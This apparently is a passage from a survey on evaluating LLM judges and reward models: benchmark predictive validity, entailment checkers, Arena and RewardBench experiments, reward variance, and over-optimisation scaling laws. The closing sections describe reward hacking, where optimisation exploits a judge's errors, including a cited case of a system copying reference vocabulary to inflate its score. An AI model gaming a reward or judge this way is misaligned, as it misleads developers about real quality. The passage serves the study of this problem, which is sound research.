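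Programs and users' votes provide labels that don't depend on the judge, but a program can reject a sensible plan that differs from its reference, and votes include personal taste. Neither method supplies the kinds of items that models fail to generate. *WANLI* similarly warns that fully automatic generation may limit a dataset to what the generating model can already handle. Real users' requests partly solve this, since people ask for things that a model might not generate.

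Benchmark builders with little human time tend to spend it on items that models disagree about. But mistakes that models share are more likely to be among the items on which every model agrees, like the mistakes that all nine of Kohli's judges made. RMGAP's random inspection can catch such mistakes, but it covers only a fifth of the data, so builders can use it to estimate how common they are but not to remove the ones in the uninspected data.

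## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts how well a judge works in use

A hard benchmark with good labels can still test the wrong thing. Predictive validity is how well a test's scores predict performance on the task the test is meant to represent. To measure it for a judge benchmark, researchers can use several judges to choose answers, filter data or train a model, then correlate the results with the judges' benchmark scores.

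A judge can be robust without being useful. One that always picks the answer with fewer factual claims might give the same verdict after any typo, paraphrase or change of order, and still be useless for choosing between two pieces of medical advice. Robustness probably helps, though, since Wu and colleagues' more robust reward model also chose better answers.

### What a good entailment score was supposed to promise

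The organisers of the first RTE challenge hoped that progress on entailment would carry over to question answering, summarising and translation. One way to test this was to reuse the training data. Developers often trained a model on MultiNLI before training it on a smaller dataset, and this tended to help on closely related tasks such as RTE. That gain shows that MultiNLI's examples are useful for training, but not that a model with a higher MultiNLI score will do better elsewhere. A change can make a dataset a better test without making it better training data, as editing sentences did in the 2020 trial.

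Checking summaries was a more direct application, because a summary is factually consistent if the source document entails everything in it. An entailment model should therefore be able to check a summary without further training. Such checks were needed, as studies from 2018 and 2019 had found factual errors in up to 30% of machine-written summaries.

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) found that ready-made entailment models were not yet good enough to tell correct summaries from incorrect ones. They released their annotations as a new test. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) describes the test as 373 items, each with a source sentence and two summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A checker succeeds if it scores the correct one higher. RewardBench used the same format five years later,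 so these entailment models were in effect early automated judges.

Part of the problem was length. SNLI and MultiNLI pair one sentence with another, or with a short passage, while a news article has dozens. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) reports that a model trained on MultiNLI did reasonably well when it compared single sentences from an article and a summary, but not when it ranked whole summaries. Training on longer premises steadily improved the results.

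*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) kept the sentence-level entailment models but used them to score pairs of sentences, one from the document and one from the summary, and then combined the scores. Its balanced accuracy across six datasets was 74.4%, 5 points better than earlier work. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing scores 50%. *TRUE*, a 2022 comparison of consistency checkers, also found that large entailment models were among the strongest.

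*Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) describes a later checker of this kind. For each summary sentence, it ranks the document's sentences by how strongly each entails that sentence, then builds a premise by adding the top-ranked ones one at a time. The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. If three sentences score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the summary gets 0.65, although a reader might reject it for one invented sentence.

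Prompted models soon took over some of this work. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, given no worked examples, ranked Falke and colleagues' pairs better than earlier methods did, and better than a human assessment from the original study. It sometimes missed an error when given the summary alone but found it when comparing the summary with a correct one. A judge's performance thus depends on the form of the question, and the form used in a benchmark may differ from the one a developer needs.

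The entailment scores did reflect a real ability, since the same models became useful checkers after a change of procedure. But they were a poor guide to how well a model would work on documents without that change. The benchmark's inputs differed from those documents, which could explain the poor prediction even if the models hadn't relied on shortcuts.

### Nine chatbots trained with nine reward models

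Frick and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of predictive validity for reward models. They trained nine copies of the openly available chatbot Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, each with a different reward model. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer the reward model scored highest became the chosen answer in a preference pair, and one at a random rank became the rejected answer. The copies learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on answers from the nine copies and three unmodified models, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

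The table sets each reward model's average accuracy on PPE's checkable pairs beside the Arena score of the chatbot it helped train.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable pairs | Trained chatbot's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
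| None (original chatbot) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The scores have margins of error of about 10 points. The best chatbot leads the original by 38 points, so it would win about 55% of votes between them. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, produced no measurable improvement.

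The two Skywork models were near the top of RewardBench's leaderboard, yet the chatbots trained with them were no better than the original. Across the nine models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. But Frick and colleagues had chosen mostly high-scoring models, and a correlation within a narrow range of scores can easily be weak or change sign by chance. The result shows that the leaderboard was a poor way to choose among the top models, though RewardBench may still have been useful for telling good reward models from bad ones.

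Developers may also have tuned their models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suggest this because scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 correlated less strongly for other developers' reward models than for the team's own.

PPE's own measures did better. Plain accuracy on its human votes was the best single predictor, ahead of more elaborate statistics, and Frick and colleagues report that it had a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. That figure is based on nine models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the top result is probably partly due to luck. And because Arena users supplied both the benchmark's votes and the votes behind the Arena scores, some of the correlation may reflect tastes particular to those users.

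A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, with a correlation as high as 0.80 for accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that a chatbot can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. If so, the single average usually given as the headline figure leaves out the most useful information.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on two uses. For best-of-N, they generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, so the benchmark accounted for about three quarters of the variation in those results (0.87² = 0.76). The 113 models covered a wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation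 easier to get than in Frick and colleagues' selection of leading models.

Benchmark scores predicted results less consistently in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the open model Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. When the reward model came from the same line of models as the one being trained, very low benchmark scores predicted worse results after training. But reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 led to about equally good results, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

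When the reward model came from a different lineage than the model being trained, results dropped sharply, even for reward models with top benchmark scores. The difference in lineage could be small. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model, but a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was a poor choice for training Tulu 3 8B SFT. Results also suffered when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used in reinforcement learning. Other benchmarks were no better at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to build a reward model from their own model, using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of downloading the reward model with the top score.

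They report the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, the one a careful developer would want to use. But this leaves out any later decline, so the experiment gives little evidence about which reward models stay reliable under prolonged training.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

A benchmark checks the order of two scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers a particular chatbot is likely to give.

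Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to each prompt, one right and one wrong, and starts by giving each half the time. Write p for its chance of giving the right answer and g for the gap between the two scores. The reward variance is p(1 − p)g². If one adjustable number θ sets p, through p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), the slope that training follows is

p(1 − p)g.

The table compares three reward models after one training step, in which θ moves by exactly the slope. The third model gets one prompt in ten backwards.

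| Scores for right and wrong answers | Accuracy | Reward variance | Right answers after one step | Right answers after unlimited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 100% | 0.0001 | 50.1% | 100% |
| 1 and 0 | 100% | 0.25 | 56.2% | 100% |
| 1 and 0, reversed on a tenth of prompts | 90% | 0.25 | 55.0% | 90% |

The first reward model never makes a mistake, but the chatbot trained with it has barely improved after one step. The third makes mistakes, but its chatbot improves much faster, although the first chatbot would eventually overtake it. Speed matters because developers usually stop training early, partly to keep the chatbot from exploiting the reward model's errors.

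In this example, multiplying the first model's scores by 50 could fix it. That may not work with more than two answers. A reward model might separate good answers from rare, terrible ones by a wide margin but barely separate the answers the chatbot usually gives. Multiplying all its scores by the same number would leave the useful differences small compared with the rest. For this reason, Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

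They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower limit tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified chatbot in which every answer has its own adjustable number, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

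The main experiment used a strong reward model in place of human judgement and trained a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters against various other reward models. One of these ranked every pair exactly as the strong model did, but its scores were deliberately made closer together. It improved the chatbot more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the chatbot's own answers correctly. After one pass through the data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement. Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers had a correlation of −0.28, but that negative figure depends on including the model with the compressed scores. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

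This helps explain Malik and colleagues' results. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also needs the scores to vary across the answers of the chatbot being trained, and the same reward model's scores can vary widely for one chatbot and little for another. In further experiments with public reward models, the best one for training differed from chatbot to chatbot, which a leaderboard with one score per reward model cannot show.

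### Choosing answers within a prompt and across prompts

Even when a judge only selects answers, how well it works depends on the kind of selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 mark, from 0 to 100, four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Choosing the answer with the highest mark achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have, although the marks had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which a developer might consider good enough.

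Most of the agreement between GPT-5's marks and true quality came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led every model to give better answers, and GPT-5 gave those answers higher marks, but this doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different marks, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. If four answers have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same mark, choosing at random yields 0.74 on average. On a matched set of pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%, although the set included some very easy pairs.

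Accuracy on preference pairs avoids this problem because both answers belong to the same prompt. But it doesn't test whether scores are comparable across prompts, which matters when a developer wants the best 30% of a large pool of answers for training data. Suppose the answers to one prompt deserve ratings of 4 and 3, and the answers to another deserve 2 and 1. A reward model that scores each pair 1 and 0 has perfect accuracy. But a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers gets the ones rated 4 and 2 instead of 4 and 3.

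Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether this happens. They trained otherwise identical reward models with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version without the term was slightly more accurate within prompts (0.761 against 0.753). But when each version selected the 30% of answers it scored highest, people had rated the more accurate version's selections 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. The same reversal appeared at 0.6 billion parameters, and the version without the term selected lower-rated answers in all five training runs at each size.

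The loss is small, and a preliminary, related comparison found no difference when a model was fine-tuned on filtered data. The experiment still shows that higher pair accuracy does not always mean better selected data. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt never changes pair accuracy, so a benchmark that measures only pair accuracy cannot detect the problem, however many items it has.

### When training searches for a judge's errors

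Models that followed the word-overlap rule still scored well on MultiNLI because exceptions to the rule were rare there. Rarity doesn't protect a judge in this way when a developer optimises against it, because optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly by mistake. This is the largest difference between the two fields. A shortcut that lowered an entailment model's score by a few points can, in a reward model, shape the behaviour of the system it trains.

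A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how. A chatbot gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the good answer above the mediocre one but, because of a spurious feature, gives the bad one the highest score. It would correctly rank 92% of random pairs of different answers. Applying best-of-N to these numbers gives the following results.

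| Answers sampled (N) | Chance that the bad answer wins | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Quality rises at first because the reward model is usually right, then falls as the search becomes more likely to find a case where the model is wrong. Researchers call this fall over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimization carefully. Human votes were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised a chatbot against a smaller model and tracked its score from the large model, which they treated as the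 truth.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases, the true score rises and then falls while the smaller reward model's score keeps going up. The best-of-N formula peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it at 60,000, so it made a real prediction.

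Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. A common safeguard, penalizing the chatbot for moving away from its original version, worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Random error doesn't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the score is then a real gain in quality, so more optimisation never makes the answers worse. For the true score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as being concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of accuracy on those answers.

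An imperfect judge therefore doesn't always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The effect of a judge's errors depends on which answers they favour. The paper also cites a 2026 case in which an automatic search over prompts raised a system's score for matching reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had learned to copy the explanations' vocabulary and was no more precise at identifying defects.

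Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the truth. Correcting for length, a well-known shortcut, did not remove the decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

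More data also helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given number of human comparisons can support. In their model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 about doubles log M, so taken at face value the formula implies that 500 times as much data raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%.

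Their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, closely fit this relationship (R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model they trained). A curve in log M without the square root fit almost equally well (0.990), so the exact form is uncertain, but both curves flatten quickly. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a chatbot.

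A fixed benchmark can't easily catch these problems, because the answers that matter most may not exist until someone optimises against the judge. The best-of-N tests in PPE partly address this. On its coding problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of samples grew, although the tests used no more than 32 samples.
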